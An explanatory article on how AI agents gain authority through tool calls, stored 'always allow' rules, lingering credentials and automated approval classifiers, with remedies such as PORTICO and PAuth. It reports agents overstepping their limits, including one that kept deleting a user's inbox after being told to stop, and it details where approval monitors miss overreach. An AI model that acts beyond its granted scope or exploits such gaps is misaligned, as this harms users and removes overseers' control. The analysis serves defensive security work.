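# How AI agents accumulate authority when no one reviews each step

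## AI agents, tool calls and the loss of step-by-step approval

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses and carries out actions through tools, in several steps, towards a goal. A chatbot using the same model only returns text for a person to read, whereas in an agent other software acts on that text, such as by running a command, sending an email or changing a row in a database. For a growing share of this work, no person reviews an action before it happens, which creates an access control problem. Each of the agent's permissions may be justified and each action may follow the rules, yet the agent can end up able to do things that nobody decided to allow.

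Programmers were the first to use agents at scale. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study by Claude's developer, Anthropic, sampled almost a million agent actions on the company's public interface and classed nearly half of them as software engineering. No other field accounted for more than a few percent. So what researchers know about how people supervise agents comes mostly from programmers, who can usually undo a bad edit, while an accounts department cannot always recover a payment.

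### From instruction to tool call

Suppose a user asks an AI agent to find out why last night's backup failed. The program around the model, which developers call the harness, sends the model this instruction and a list of tools, each with a name, a description and the inputs it takes. The model responds with either an answer for the user or a request to use a tool, perhaps to read a log file. The harness carries out the request, adds the contents of the log to the conversation and sends everything back to the model, whose next request depends on what the log contained. This repeats until the model gives a final answer or a person stops it. One instruction can lead to a hundred requests, in a sequence that neither the user nor the developer wrote beforehand.

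Each of these is a tool call, an agent's request to run a named operation such as a database query, a shell command or a request to an API (application programming interface), the set of operations that one program offers to others. Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting models to outside services. Yan (2026) explains in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* that the agent's program asks a server for its list of tools and then invokes one by name. Yan adds that no central authority verifies whether a tool's name and description fully cover what it does.

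An example that the Model Context Protocol (2026) project published in July shows how little a tool call contains. It has a method (`tools/call`), the name of a tool (`search`), the arguments (a query for "otters"), and some data about the protocol version and the calling program. A server can check whether the caller is allowed to search, but the call has no field for the task it serves. The July version of the protocol also removed sessions, so each request is sent separately, with no record of what the caller did earlier.

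### Credentials, least privilege and access reviews

The service that receives a tool call needs proof that the caller has access. This proof is called a credential, and agents use several kinds.

An API key is a long secret string that gives whoever sends it the access attached to the key. Many keys stay valid until someone deletes them. An application gets an OAuth token when a user approves its request on a consent screen. For example, a user logs in to a mail provider and agrees that an application may read mail, and the provider issues the application a token without revealing the user's password. The token carries scopes, which are named limits such as "read mail" or "send mail". Tokens often expire within hours, but the application can commonly renew them without asking the user again. A service account belongs to a piece of software rather than a person. A role is a named bundle of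 permissions, such as "Reader", that an administrator assigns to an account.

A permission is an operation that the access rules currently let the agent perform directly. A grant is the recorded decision that gives the agent a permission, made when someone assigns a role, agrees to a scope or stores an approval. Microsoft observes in its July 2026 guidance that teams often cannot say whether an agent acts under its own identity, a user's delegated scopes or some mixture, although this determines who is accountable for the result.

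The standard advice on how much access to give is the principle of least privilege, which the computer scientist Jerome Saltzer formulated in 1974. Under this principle, every program and every user should work with the least privilege that the job requires. A backup program, for example, does not need permission to install software. The principle is harder to apply to an agent because the model chooses the steps as it works, so the administrator has to guess which operations the job will need. Granting too little access causes failures and complaints within the day, while granting too much causes no visible trouble.

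Access reviews exist partly to correct such guesses. At set intervals, often every quarter or year, a manager or system owner goes through a list of accounts and confirms or withdraws each account's roles and scopes. Microsoft recommends regular reviews for agents, and a new approval whenever an agent's workflow changes materially.

### The approval settings in use

An agent's credentials determine what an outside service will accept, but the harness controls whether a person must approve a tool call before it is sent. Under per-step review, a person approves each consequential call before it runs. The Model Context Protocol specification recommends that a human always be able to deny a call, but it does not prescribe how to ask, so practice differs between products.

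Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for programmers, offers most of the approval arrangements now in use, and Anthropic documents them in detail. In Manual mode, before running a project's tests, Claude Code shows the user the command, a one-line description and a short list of answers. "Yes" runs the command once. Another answer runs it and stops Claude Code from asking about such commands again. Claude Code saves this "always allow" answer as a rule in a settings file. The rule applies to later sessions anywhere in the same code repository, so an approval given during one task also covers later tasks that the user had not foreseen. Approvals for file edits expire when the session ends.

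Users can also write rules in advance. An allowlist names the operations an agent may run without asking, and easily missed details in its wording can change how much it permits. A rule for `git log *` covers only commands that show a project's history, while `git *` covers every git command, including those that delete or publish work. Other rules require the agent to ask first or block a call outright, and a block overrides all other rules.

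The harness enforces all these rules. A plain-language instruction to the model influences what the agent attempts, but it does not change what the harness allows. Yan describes a safety researcher who told an agent to confirm before acting. The agent began deleting messages from her real inbox and continued after she told it to stop.

Some products ask the user to approve a whole plan instead of each step. Others let the agent act freely inside a sandbox, a closed-off environment with limited access to files and networks. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), a survey of approval designs, cites Anthropic's own figure that sandboxing reduced approval prompts in Claude Code by 84%.

 

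Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a system in which a second language model approves or blocks an agent's actions in place of the user. File reads and searches pass without a check, and so do edits inside the project. Almost everything else goes to the second model, a classifier that receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls but not the agent's own explanations, so the agent cannot use them to persuade it. The classifier first makes a quick yes-or-no decision that errs towards blocking, then takes a slower pass, with written reasoning, over anything it flagged. After three blocked calls in a row, or twenty in a session, the decision returns to a person.

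The classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary tool calls by Anthropic's staff. It let through about nine of 52 real cases in which the agent had overstepped (17%), though this is a small sample. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but treated an earlier remark or approval as consent for an action it did not cover.

Automatic approval is now the default in Claude Code. Anthropic switched new sessions on its Pro, Max, Ultra and Team plans to auto mode from 14 August (*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, 2026). Anthropic's later *Permission modes* lists auto mode as the built-in starting mode for interactive sessions on every plan and warns that it does not guarantee safety. Users who want to approve each step generally have to select a mode that lets them do so.

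### Why people stop approving each step

The most obvious reason people stop approving each step is the number of tool calls. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115 for *Let the Agent Do It?*. One interviewee saw no way to get through all the requests. Another objected to clicking something every ten seconds, which cancels out the speed that made the agent worth using. Even a few prompts can delay work, since an agent waiting for an answer gets nothing done while its user is in a meeting.

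Habit can also weaken review. Of the 107 respondents who answered the questions on permissions, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 20.6% said they approved by default, and 33.6% said they had become less careful over time. Salerno and colleagues suspect that the last figure is too low because it is self-reported. However, 76.6% look more closely at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges. This extra scrutiny is sensible when a single call is dangerous, but it helps much less when the harm comes from several calls that each look harmless.

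Approval prompts often give even a careful reader too little information to judge an action. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 user reports and finds that an uninformative prompt played a part in 31. A request to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it runs whatever code the script contains. In 80 of the reports, the user had let actions run without prompts. *Options, Not Clicks* (2026) finds, in the pre-screening for a small experiment, that 13 of 16 participants used "Always Allow" simply to stop the prompts.

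In Anthropic's usage data, which cover far more people, Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, up from 93% in the company's earlier account. They reject 39% of the plans the agent presents. A quarter of interactive sessions start with prompts switched off, and 62% of users have either used that setting or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. The 97% approval rate proves little by itself, since most requests are probably harmless.

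A controlled test gives better evidence. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one approval prompt with a plainly dangerous command. Testers refused the command 13.6% of the time, while the classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers may have been careless because they weren't working on their own projects and had nothing to lose, and Anthropic published the result to justify a change in its own product. Still, refusals fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, as one would expect if testers were clicking out of habit.

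The results of Yan's experiment are more favorable to human review. It put 113 people without software backgrounds in charge of a simulated day of 18 agent actions, seven of which went beyond what they had asked for. Some approved each action, some relied on automated review, and the rest set standing rules in advance. The standing rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than approval of each action and 14.5 points less than automated review, so the people who answered every prompt did at least as well as the automated review. But 18 prompts leave little time for approval to become a habit. People who set standing rules also still had decisions to make during the day, because they chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules. They then approved much of the overreach when asked.

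People let agents do more without approval as they gain experience with them. Anthropic found in its February study that newer Claude Code users let everything run without approval in roughly 20% of sessions, while users with about 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Manual approval was still the default at the time. On the public interface, 87% of tool calls in the simplest tasks had some human involvement, compared with 67% in highly complex tasks, partly because approving each step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows.

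Anthropic does not interpret this as people giving up control, because experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. This suggests that they watch the work and step in when something looks wrong. That interpretation is reasonable for a programmer at a screen, but it depends on someone watching and on the problem being visible in the work at hand. The public-interface data cannot show whether people keep control, because Anthropic had to analyse those calls in isolation and could not reconstruct how they combined into longer sequences.

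Figures from outside programming are scarce and weaker. ITPro's *AI agents are gaining employee-level access. How partners can stop over-privileged automation* reports a survey of 800 IT leaders in Britain and the United States. A quarter of organisations required human review before high-risk AI actions, down from 40% six months earlier. The article's author co-founded JumpCloud, the access-management company behind the survey, so the direction of the change is more reliable than its size.

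### An accounts-payable agent

A hypothetical company uses an agent in accounts payable, the department that pays suppliers' invoices. The agent reads supplier email through an OAuth token with a scope for reading mail. It schedules payments through a service account whose role allows any payment under $5,000 without sign-off. Someone in finance must approve larger payments.

Over the following months, suppliers keep writing in with new addresses and bank details, and a clerk has to copy each change by hand, so the company lets the agent edit supplier records too. Microsoft describes the same pattern in real deployments, where a team gives an agent a read-only role, the work expands to fixing what the agent finds, and the team adds write access without rethinking the role. The ITPro article, which also uses an invoice agent as its example, would require approval for changes to supplier bank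 details. At the invented company, an administrator extends the role without adding that requirement, records the reason and closes the ticket.

The company's finance manual also requires a person to approve payments to a new supplier once they exceed 50,000 in a month. The payment system compares each payment with the 5,000 limit, but no software adds up the agent's payments to each supplier during the month.

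## Permission, authority and three ways authority can grow

Researchers in capability security, an approach to access control that goes back to the 1960s, distinguish an agent's permissions from its authority, which is everything the agent can bring about. The accounts-payable agent's role lists the operations it may perform, such as editing a supplier record. The consequences of an edit depend on other software, for instance on whether the payment system takes the supplier's bank details from that record. An administrator could therefore read the whole role and still not know what the agent can cause to happen.

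### Effects without permission

*Robust Composition* (Miller, 2006), a doctoral thesis on combining programs that may not trust each other, defines a permission as a direct right of access to something, such as a file or another program. Authority is the effects a program may cause, either by using its own permissions or by working through other programs it has permission to contact.

Miller's example has two programs, Alice and Bob, and the Unix file `/etc/passwd`, which lists a computer's user accounts. Alice has permission to write to the file and Bob does not. But Bob may send messages to Alice, and Alice writes whatever text Bob sends to the file. Bob therefore has authority to write to the file. This authority depends on Alice's permission to write, Bob's permission to contact Alice, and how Alice's code handles Bob's messages. If a programmer changes Alice so that it ignores Bob, Bob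 loses this authority even though no permissions have changed.

Miller and Shapiro point out in *Paradigm Regained* that earlier analyses of access control considered only how permissions were arranged and left out what programs do with them. Miller's definitions were informal, and Drossopoulou, Noble and colleagues (2016) restated them in a small formal programming language in *Permission and Authority Revisited*.

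The number of permissions an agent has depends on the level at which we describe the system. An allowlist rule that lets Claude Code run one script is a single permission in the harness, but the script may open hundreds of files, each under its own rule in the operating system. Miller treats permission as relative to the level of description and authority as the same at every level. He also finds it unclear whether the "privilege" in the principle of least privilege means permission or authority. An agent whose only permission is to send requests to a program with administrator rights may still have a great deal of authority.

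### What an agent can do and what it has a right to do

Authority also differs from technical capability, which is the skill of the model and the software around it. A model that writes flawless database commands has no authority over a database it cannot connect to. Conversely, an agent may have permission to make a damaging series of calls but run on a model too weak to find it. Counting that damage as part of the agent's authority is still safer, because a company can replace the model with a more capable one without changing the agent's permissions.

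Authority in Miller's sense also doesn't imply a right to act. Someone with a stolen password has authority over the account. Bucci and Lu use the word differently in *Governance of Delegated Authority Problem Space Report*, a draft for the Decentralized Identity Foundation. For them, "authority" means the legitimate right to act, as opposed to what a system is able to do. They warn that without working controls, systems act to the limits of what they can do.

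An example from Nicol's *Permity* (2026), a thread on a mailing list for capability researchers, shows the difference between permission and authority. Rob Meijer, a participant, imagines lending someone his car. The borrower can drive a pregnant wife to hospital, which Meijer intends, or drive the car into a canal, which he does not. He cannot lend a car that will do only one of these. An administrator who gives an agent access to a payment system has much the same problem.

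### The confused deputy

A program can also use its authority on behalf of someone who has no right to it. Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) describes an accident about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Hardy calls the story "nearly true" because he changed some inessential details.

Tymshare kept a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the machine can run, in a directory named SYSX. Anyone who ran the compiler could name a file to receive debugging output. Tymshare also had the compiler collect statistics on which language features people used and write them to a file in SYSX called STAT. To allow this, the staff gave the compiler a "home files license", which let it write to any file in its own directory. That directory also contained BILL, which held the company's billing information.

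A user who had learned the name BILL then gave it to the compiler as the file for debugging output. The compiler requested write access to BILL from the operating system, which allowed it because the compiler had the license. The debugging output overwrote the billing information.

The user chose the file, but the access came from the compiler's license. The request would have failed with the user's own access. In Miller's terms, the user had no permission to write to BILL but had the authority to destroy it through the compiler. The deputy in Hardy's title is the compiler, which acted for two parties. The compiler wrote statistics for Tymshare and debugging output for the user, and it had no way to tell the operating system which party a request was for.

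The obvious fixes did not work well. The compiler could not refuse every file in another directory, because users had good reasons to name such files. A special check for BILL would have left the other sensitive files in SYSX exposed. Tymshare added a system call that let the compiler choose between its own license and the user's access, but some applications soon needed more than two choices.

Hardy's preferred solution is to give the compiler a capability for each file. A capability is a reference that both identifies a resource and allows the holder to use it. The compiler would hold one for STAT and receive another from the user for the debugging file. A user without access to BILL would have no capability for BILL to pass on. Hardy had a stake in this solution because he was senior architect at Key Logic, which built an operating system on capabilities, but his account of what went wrong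 does not depend on that product.

### Ambient authority

The compiler could make this mistake because it never had to choose which access to use. In *Capability Myths Demolished*, Miller, Yee and Shapiro (2003) call this ambient authority, which they define as authority that is "exercised, but not selected, by its user". (They use "authority" for the ability to access a resource, which is closer to what Miller's later thesis calls permission.) They compare ambient authority to a world of doors without keys, where each door opens by itself for anyone deemed worthy. Similarly, when a Unix program opens a file, it supplies the file's name but no credential, and the request succeeds or fails. In an everyday example from Habitat Chronicles (2017), a user clicks "Save" in Microsoft Word and the operating system checks whether that user may write to the document.

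Miller's thesis compares two Unix commands that both copy a file. In `cp foo.txt bar.txt`, `cp` receives two file names and opens the files itself, so it needs access to any file the user might name. In `cat < foo.txt > bar.txt`, the shell opens the two files and passes the open files to `cat`. `cat` needs no other access, although in practice Unix runs both programs with all of the user's access.

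An agent's tool call resembles the `cp` command. The model writes a tool's name and some arguments, perhaps a supplier number and an amount, and the harness or the service account supplies the access. The payment system accepts the call because of the account's role, regardless of why the model wrote it. OAuth tokens are a partial exception because the harness has to present the right one for each service, and a token for reading mail cannot make payments. But that token covers every message in the mailbox, and the agent does not select access to one message for one purpose. A broader credential therefore makes more of the agent's authority ambient.

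The accounts-payable agent could therefore make the same mistake as the compiler. Suppose one supplier emails a request to change another supplier's bank details. The sender has no access to supplier records, but the agent does, and if it makes the change, the records system receives a valid call from an account with the right role. The mistake is harder to prevent in the agent because a language model receives the company's instructions and the supplier's email as text in the same conversation. In the compiler, separate parts of the code wrote the statistics and the debugging output, so a programmer could at least label each request with its purpose.

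Removing ambient authority makes such mistakes avoidable, but Miller and colleagues do not claim that it prevents them. A program that tries every credential it holds until one works can still use one for the wrong purpose. The same would be true of an agent that tries another token whenever one is refused.

### Growth in grants, in reach and in total effect

Authority can increase in three ways, each of which the invented company could experience within a few months.

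| Kind of growth | What changes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| In grants | The agent holds more permissions | An administrator lets the payment agent edit supplier records |
| In reach | The same permissions lead to further effects, because something else has changed | An update makes the payment system take bank details from supplier records, so an edit can now redirect money |
| In total effect | Small permitted effects add up past a limit | Eleven payments of $4,900 bring a new supplier to $53,900 in a month, past the $50,000 that requires a person's approval |

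Hardy's compiler is a case of growth in grants. He says the code that wrote debugging output was correct when it was written and became wrong when Tymshare added the license. To foresee the problem, someone would have had to examine every situation in which the compiler wrote a file. Grants can also build up through small approvals. Miller, Tulloh and Shapiro describe personal computer systems in which users add authority step by step through dialog boxes, giving up safety "piecemeal" for functionality. The "always allow" answers in Claude Code can have the same result.

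The compiler's authority could also grow in reach. Hardy asks whether Tymshare would have to modify the compiler whenever someone added a file to SYSX. The license covered the directory, so the compiler could damage each new sensitive file added there without being granted any new permission. Alan Karp, another participant in Nicol's thread, gives the general rule that if a program you may call changes its behaviour, your authority changes even though your permission stays the same. Growth in reach is therefore hard to find in the agent's own account, because the entries there haven't changed. The change is in another system, and the people who made it may not know that the agent exists.

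An agent's total effect can grow without a new grant of permission or a change in other software. Bucci and Lu allow for this when they note that earlier actions may change the scope within which a delegate may act.

### The objection that nothing accumulated

Someone who accepts these definitions can still deny that authority accumulates. The argument goes as follows:

1. An agent can act only through calls that its permissions allow.
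2. The agent's permissions have not changed since day one.
3. Any series of calls that it makes on day 90 was therefore available to it on day one.
4. Authority includes every effect that permitted calls can bring about.
5. Whatever the agent causes on day 90 was therefore within its authority on day one, and nothing has accumulated.

This is correct if permissions are fixed and nothing in the environment changes except through the agent's own calls. Let R(s) be the set of effects the agent can reach when the system is in state s, and suppose one call moves the system from s to a new state t. The agent could already have reached any effect in R(t) from s by making that call first. So R(t) is contained in R(s), and the agent's own actions can shrink the set of reachable effects but never add to it. Even when the agent gives itself a role it has permission to take, its authority doesn't grow,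 because the permissions this adds to its current list were within reach from the start.

A coding agent in a sandbox with no network, a fixed copy of the files and a clean start for each task comes close to meeting these conditions. A complete analysis on day one would then cover everything the agent could ever do. If the analysis was incomplete, the objection still holds, but the people who approved the access unknowingly gave the agent too much authority at the outset. They needed a better analysis before granting access, because there was no later growth for monitoring to detect.

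For most agents at work in a company, however, the conditions fail, because new grants mean that permissions are not fixed. A reviewer needs to know what an agent can bring about by its own calls, given the grants and software in place at the time. By that measure, the payment agent's authority grew when the administrator let it edit supplier records. A defender could reply that the administrator was also part of the system, so the extra permission was always going to arrive. Miller's category of eventual permissions does depend on the behaviour of everyone who might grant one. But no reviewer could examine an agent's authority on day one if it included the results of decisions that administrators had yet to make.

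An agent's authority can grow even when its permissions stay fixed, because the systems around it change. The agent can make the same calls on day 90 as on day one, but those calls may have different effects. Editing a bank account number only changed a record before the payment system's update, but afterwards the same edit could send money to a stranger. Miller and colleagues make a related point when they criticise comparisons of security systems based on a static table of access rights. They argue that a description of a security mechanism is incomplete without the rules for how access can change over time.

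The objection is partly right about totals. Eleven payments of $4,900 were within the agent's authority from the beginning, so in Miller's strict sense its authority has not grown. But the amount paid has grown, and the finance manual's limit applies to that amount. On day one, no single permitted payment could take a new supplier past $50,000 for the month, but after ten payments of $4,900, the next one can. The company needs to know the running total to judge that payment, even if it worked out in advance every series of payments the agent could make.

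### Two hard cases

An agent may be unable to open a payroll file but able to ask a reporting program that can. In Nicol's thread, Karp gives the familiar example of a website's home page. Only the site's administrator and server have permission to read the file that contains the page, but any visitor can see the contents because the server reads the file and sends them to the visitor. An analysis of permissions alone would wrongly suggest that secrets were safe in that file.

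The agent's authority over the payroll file depends on what the reporting program does. If the program returns any file on request, the agent has authority to learn every salary. If it returns only a company-wide total, the agent has authority to learn that total. If it refuses requests from the agent's account, the agent has no authority over the file by this route, although the two programs can still communicate. In the same thread, Miller objects to describing authority as "reachability", a mistake he says even specialists make. A chain of connections from the agent to the file shows that an effect might be possible, but the programs' behaviour determines whether it is. Miller's thesis accepts a cautious upper estimate because computing the exact answer is intractable. A link in the chain may also be a person, such as a clerk who pays whatever the agent recommends.

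The other case is an agent that holds a permission it never uses. Suppose the payment agent's role allows it to delete supplier records, and in a year of work it has deleted none. The permission still counts in full towards its authority, because authority covers what the agent could do. Behaviour matters in Miller's definition, but the agent's next call depends on whatever text it reads next, and a year of handling ordinary invoices well is weak evidence of how it will respond to an email that asks for a deletion. A reviewer can often read the code of the programs around the agent and rely on what it does, but it is prudent to assume that the agent itself may make any call its permissions allow.

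A permission that the agent cannot exercise gives it no present authority. Matt Rice, also writing in the thread, points out that access rules may allow an operation while the resources it needs are out of reach, as when a traffic light is green but the drawbridge beyond it is up. If a firewall blocks every route to the supplier database, the agent cannot delete records there even if it has permission to. It would gain the authority to do so as soon as a network engineer opened a route for some other purpose, even though the agent's role had not changed.

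## Approvals and credentials that outlast their task

An agent's authority grows when it receives new permissions and keeps the old ones, often without anyone intending it. A person approves something for one job, the job ends, and the permission stays in force. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Consent Outlives Context*, call this residual authority, meaning authority that is still usable after the conditions that justified it have gone. An approval that gives an agent exactly the access it needs on Monday can give it too much by Friday, even if nobody has changed the approval. People who apply the principle of least privilege when they grant access can easily forget to apply it again later.

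### From one answer to a stored rule

When a user chooses "always allow", the harness saves a rule to check later tool calls against. The user saw the complete command and knew which task it served, but the saved rule usually contains much less. In Google's Gemini CLI, for example, a user might approve `chmod 644 note.txt`, which lets everyone read a note but only its owner edit it. Gemini CLI stores only the command root, `chmod`, so the agent can then change the access settings of other files without asking.

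Zhang and colleagues worked out what eight coding agents store when a user approves an action. In each agent's source code, they started at the code that determines whether to prompt the user and traced the logic back to the code that saves the user's answer. They then created approvals in the products themselves, varied later actions one detail at a time, and checked whether the product prompted again. As a control, they included an action that nobody had approved, to confirm that prompts were still on.

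Four of the eight agents turn an approval into a reusable rule. They are Gemini CLI, OpenAI's Codex, and the open-source agents Goose and OpenCode.

| Agent | What the rule contains | What it then allows | Share of normally gated actions allowed after 64 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goose | The tool's name, such as `shell` | Any call to that tool | 1.00 |
| Gemini CLI | The command root, such as `chmod` | That command with other arguments | 0.84 |
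| Codex | A command prefix, such as `python3 runner.py` | Any command that begins the same way | 0.12 |
| OpenCode | The exact command | The same command in the same project | 0.11 |

Codex saves approved commands as rules in one file that covers all of a user's projects. Each rule records the opening words of the command, but not the task, the project or the reason for the approval. An approval given while testing a toy program therefore still applies when Codex later works on the company's payroll code.

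The other four agents don't build lasting rules from approvals in this way. Cline and Continue use settings for whole capabilities or tools, OpenHands keeps an approval only for the current conversation, and Aider stores refusals.

Even a rule that approves only an exact command, such as `python3 runner.py`, doesn't record what the script contained when the user approved it. If a colleague later rewrites the script so that it also emails its results to a client, the old approval covers the email too. Zhang and colleagues show that attackers can abuse retained approvals, and that narrower rules reduce the danger without removing it.

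### How quickly stored rules add up

To measure the accumulation, Zhang and colleagues used Terminal-Bench, a collection of test jobs for agents that work on a command line. They built up the rules that each agent would have stored after a number of harmless tasks, up to 64, and checked those rules against actions from tasks outside that history. They call their measure conditional history exposure (CHE):

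CHE(h) = P(the agent allows the action after h tasks | it would not have allowed the action at the start)

The condition after the bar excludes actions that the agent never asks about. Suppose a test has 100 actions, and the agent would run 20 of them without asking from the first day, so only the other 80 count. If the stored rules allow 67 of those 80 after 64 tasks, exposure is 67/80, or about 0.84.

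Goose's exposure reaches 1.00 after a single task. Its rules contain only a tool's name, and one tool can run any shell command, so the first approval probably covers everything the benchmark requires. Gemini CLI goes from 0.12 after one task to 0.44 after two and 0.84 after 64. Codex and OpenCode rise slowly to 0.12 and 0.11. Exposure to a given set of actions cannot fall unless a rule expires or someone deletes one.

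Codex and OpenCode end up with surprisingly similar exposure, given that one stores the beginning of a command and the other stores all of it. A broader rule adds exposure only when a later command matches it but wouldn't match the narrower rule, and that seldom happened in these tasks. A rule's wording therefore only partly predicts how much it will allow in practice.

The figures come from benchmark tasks and reconstructed rules, not from observing programmers at work, which limits how far they apply elsewhere. A team that runs the same few commands in one repository every day might see much higher exposure with Codex than a varied benchmark suggests, but a user who grants only one-time approvals stores no rules. The figures also reflect the early September 2026 releases of the four products, and an update could change how any of them saves approvals.

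CHE counts actions regardless of how dangerous they are. A rule that spares the user a prompt about running tests raises the score as much as one that allows a deletion, so the score measures convenience as well as risk. After 64 tasks, a Codex user must still answer prompts for about 88% of the actions that Codex normally asks about, while a Goose user answers none. The table doesn't show that Codex has solved the problem, because someone facing that many prompts may stop reading them.

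### Tokens and roles that survive a pilot

Credentials can also outlast their task. When the invented company let its payment agent read supplier email, the mail provider issued a token that the application can keep renewing. The provider receives no notice when the task that required this access ends.

Many of these credentials are bearer tokens, which work for whoever holds them. Sharma, Jiang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Beyond OAuth* that a server cannot distinguish between actions that a token's scope permits. A request left over from a finished project looks the same as one for today's work. Zhang and colleagues cite Meta's assistant Muse, where capabilities that users had delegated earlier remained accessible through an account token. Leftover tokens are also worth stealing, as the 2025 theft of OAuth tokens from Salesloft's Drift chat service showed.

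A token labeled with a task's name and an expiry date can still be used for other tasks. *Compromise Is Not Consequence* (2026) tests a token that has both but does not restrict actions or resources. A second token lists the permitted actions and resources, which the researchers had to supply themselves. A third also requires proof that the sender holds a private key, so a thief who copies only the token cannot use it. But the key does not remove residual authority, because the agent that rightfully holds it can keep using the token until it expires.

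Roles can survive in the same way. Suppose the company had started with a six-week pilot, and the project team had given the agent a role that let it read the whole payments archive so that they could compare its work with the clerks'. The pilot succeeds, and the agent goes into regular use under the same account. Nobody removes the role, because doing so might break a report that somebody relies on, and the people who would know have moved on to other projects.

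The agent may also have changed since the pilot. Shajari (2026), in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, argues that a new model, tool or memory can undermine the evidence on which an organisation granted access. On this view, the company shouldn't assume that a role it gave to last year's agent still suits this year's, even if both use the same account. Changed conditions can have the same effect. A trading agent that performed well in calm markets may need tighter limits in a crash, even though its software is identical.

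Removing old access is harder when one holder has passed it to another. *ResidualAuth* (Choi, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that schedules a data export before the organisation revokes the permission it gave the agent's manager. The export must not run if the agent's permission depended entirely on the manager's, but it may run if the organisation had also given the agent permission directly. Before the revocation, a list of current permissions would look identical in both cases.

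Choi and colleagues prove that with N agents or accounts below the organisation, at least 2^(N(N−1)/2) states of the grant records can agree on who can reach whom through chains of grants, yet require different decisions after some later revocation. For ten accounts, that is at least 2^45, or about 35 trillion, states. Only 45 bits are needed to tell these states apart, but someone has to record where each grant came from, because nobody can work it out later from the current permissions.

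### Withdrawing access when a subtask ends

One remedy is to tie each permission to the work that needs it. Santos-Grueiro (2026) does this in *Lingering Authority* with PORTICO, a runtime monitor for coding agents. For each task, PORTICO works from a written contract that sets out what the agent can use from the start, what it may request later, which events end those later grants, and what is always forbidden.

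In one example, an agent has to add a timeout setting to a program. It starts with access to `src/api.py` and the related tests, then finds that it must also change `src/serialization.py`. It requests access to the second file, and PORTICO issues temporary handles, references that work only for that file and grant. After the agent makes the edit and the tests pass, PORTICO cancels the handles and rejects any attempt to reuse them. The file's name may remain in the conversation, but the agent needs a new grant to open the file again.

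The model cannot prolong or reopen a grant by claiming that it still has work to do. PORTICO acts only on events from trusted sources, such as the result of a test that PORTICO launched or a decision by an authenticated person.

Santos-Grueiro compared PORTICO with a version that issued the same grants at the same moments but never cancelled them. Both completed their task in all ten runs. When the agent tried to reuse its access afterwards, PORTICO refused all ten attempts and the other version allowed all ten. This is good evidence that cancellation works as designed, but it does not show how often agents would reuse old access in ordinary work, because the attempt was part of the test.

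In a larger set of coding runs, agents under PORTICO completed fewer tasks than agents under a fixed allowlist, 161 of 185 compared with 180. But 8% of the allowlist runs went outside the permitted scope, while none of the PORTICO runs did. A stricter version that never granted anything beyond the starting access completed only 21% of tasks, so temporary grants recovered most of the work that a narrow starting list would have blocked.

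The gap was wider in another test with contracts for real software projects. Agents succeeded in 31 of 42 combinations of contract and model when PORTICO withdrew access, and in all 42 when access lasted for the whole task. Some contracts ended access too early or offered no way to regain it, and some models failed to ask again. Santos-Grueiro did not measure how long the contracts take to write. Writing them could be the biggest drawback for a company whose agents do a new kind of job every day.

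Withdrawal of authority also has to apply to actions that a system has approved but not yet carried out. In Shajari's example, a trading order waits in a queue after approval under version 41 of an agent's authority. New evidence then lowers the agent's trading limit, which creates version 42. A program that treats everything in the queue as approved would still send the order. Shajari's system checks the version number immediately before sending the order and rejects the order because the version has changed. The tests cover only simulated trading.

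### Approving the task instead of the tool

Sharma and colleagues would go further and stop granting general permissions for the task. They note that when a user asks an agent to send $100 to Bob, a bank using OAuth can only ask whether the agent may make transfers. If the user agrees, the permission also covers other amounts and recipients, and it remains in effect after Bob has his money.

Finer scopes would not fully solve this. A bank could offer a scope for transfers up to $500, but the number of combinations of amount, recipient and date is enormous. Some amounts also aren't known in advance, as when a user says, "If my Citi card balance is over $1,000, pay a quarter of it from my Chase account."

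Their system, PAuth, treats the user's signed instruction as the approval. For the card payment it works roughly as follows:

1. The instruction goes to both banks. A language model at each bank translates it into a short program, and ordinary software extracts from that program the calls the bank should expect.
2. The agent asks Citi for the balance. Citi returns $1,200, with a digital signature that ties the figure to the request that produced it.
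3. The agent asks Chase to pay $300 and attaches Citi's signed figure.
4. Chase checks the signature, confirms that 1,200 is more than 1,000, divides by four and accepts the payment.

If the agent asks for $301 or names another recipient, Chase asks the user about that specific payment. The user never has to approve the lookup or the arithmetic, and the agent doesn't keep a general permission to make transfers.

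PAuth passed all 100 benchmark tasks when their instructions were complete. It also stopped all 634 calls that departed from the task, referring them to the user. With the original wording, it passed 71 tasks. The other 29 left out details or pointed to information elsewhere, such as in a file, so the server could not work out the expected values and had to ask the user.

The accounts-payable agent would often have this problem. It might be told to pay the invoices that arrived today, but the amounts and account numbers are in the emails. Unless someone added those details to the instruction first, the payment server would require approval for each invoice. That may be desirable for a new supplier, but having to approve every invoice would remove much of the reason for having the agent.

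PAuth also requires banks, mail providers and other companies to change their systems. Each server needs a language model and must see the text of the task. Translation cost between $0.002 and $0.038 per task in the tests, so persuading the companies is a bigger obstacle than the expense. Sharma and colleagues suggest that an organisation could instead run a trusted intermediary that checks calls and holds the OAuth tokens itself. The tokens would then still exist, and security would depend on the intermediary. The security argument for PAuth also assumes that the server's model translates correctly and that users read each task carefully before submitting it.

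### Reusable rules with narrower limits

A less disruptive remedy is to keep "always allow" but make the user choose what it covers. *Options, Not Clicks* presents ConLeash, a system that describes each tool call by where its data come from, where they go, whether they are sensitive, and what the call does, such as read, write or delete. Each stored rule has the same four parts, and ConLeash allows a new call only if every part of the call falls within the corresponding part of a rule.

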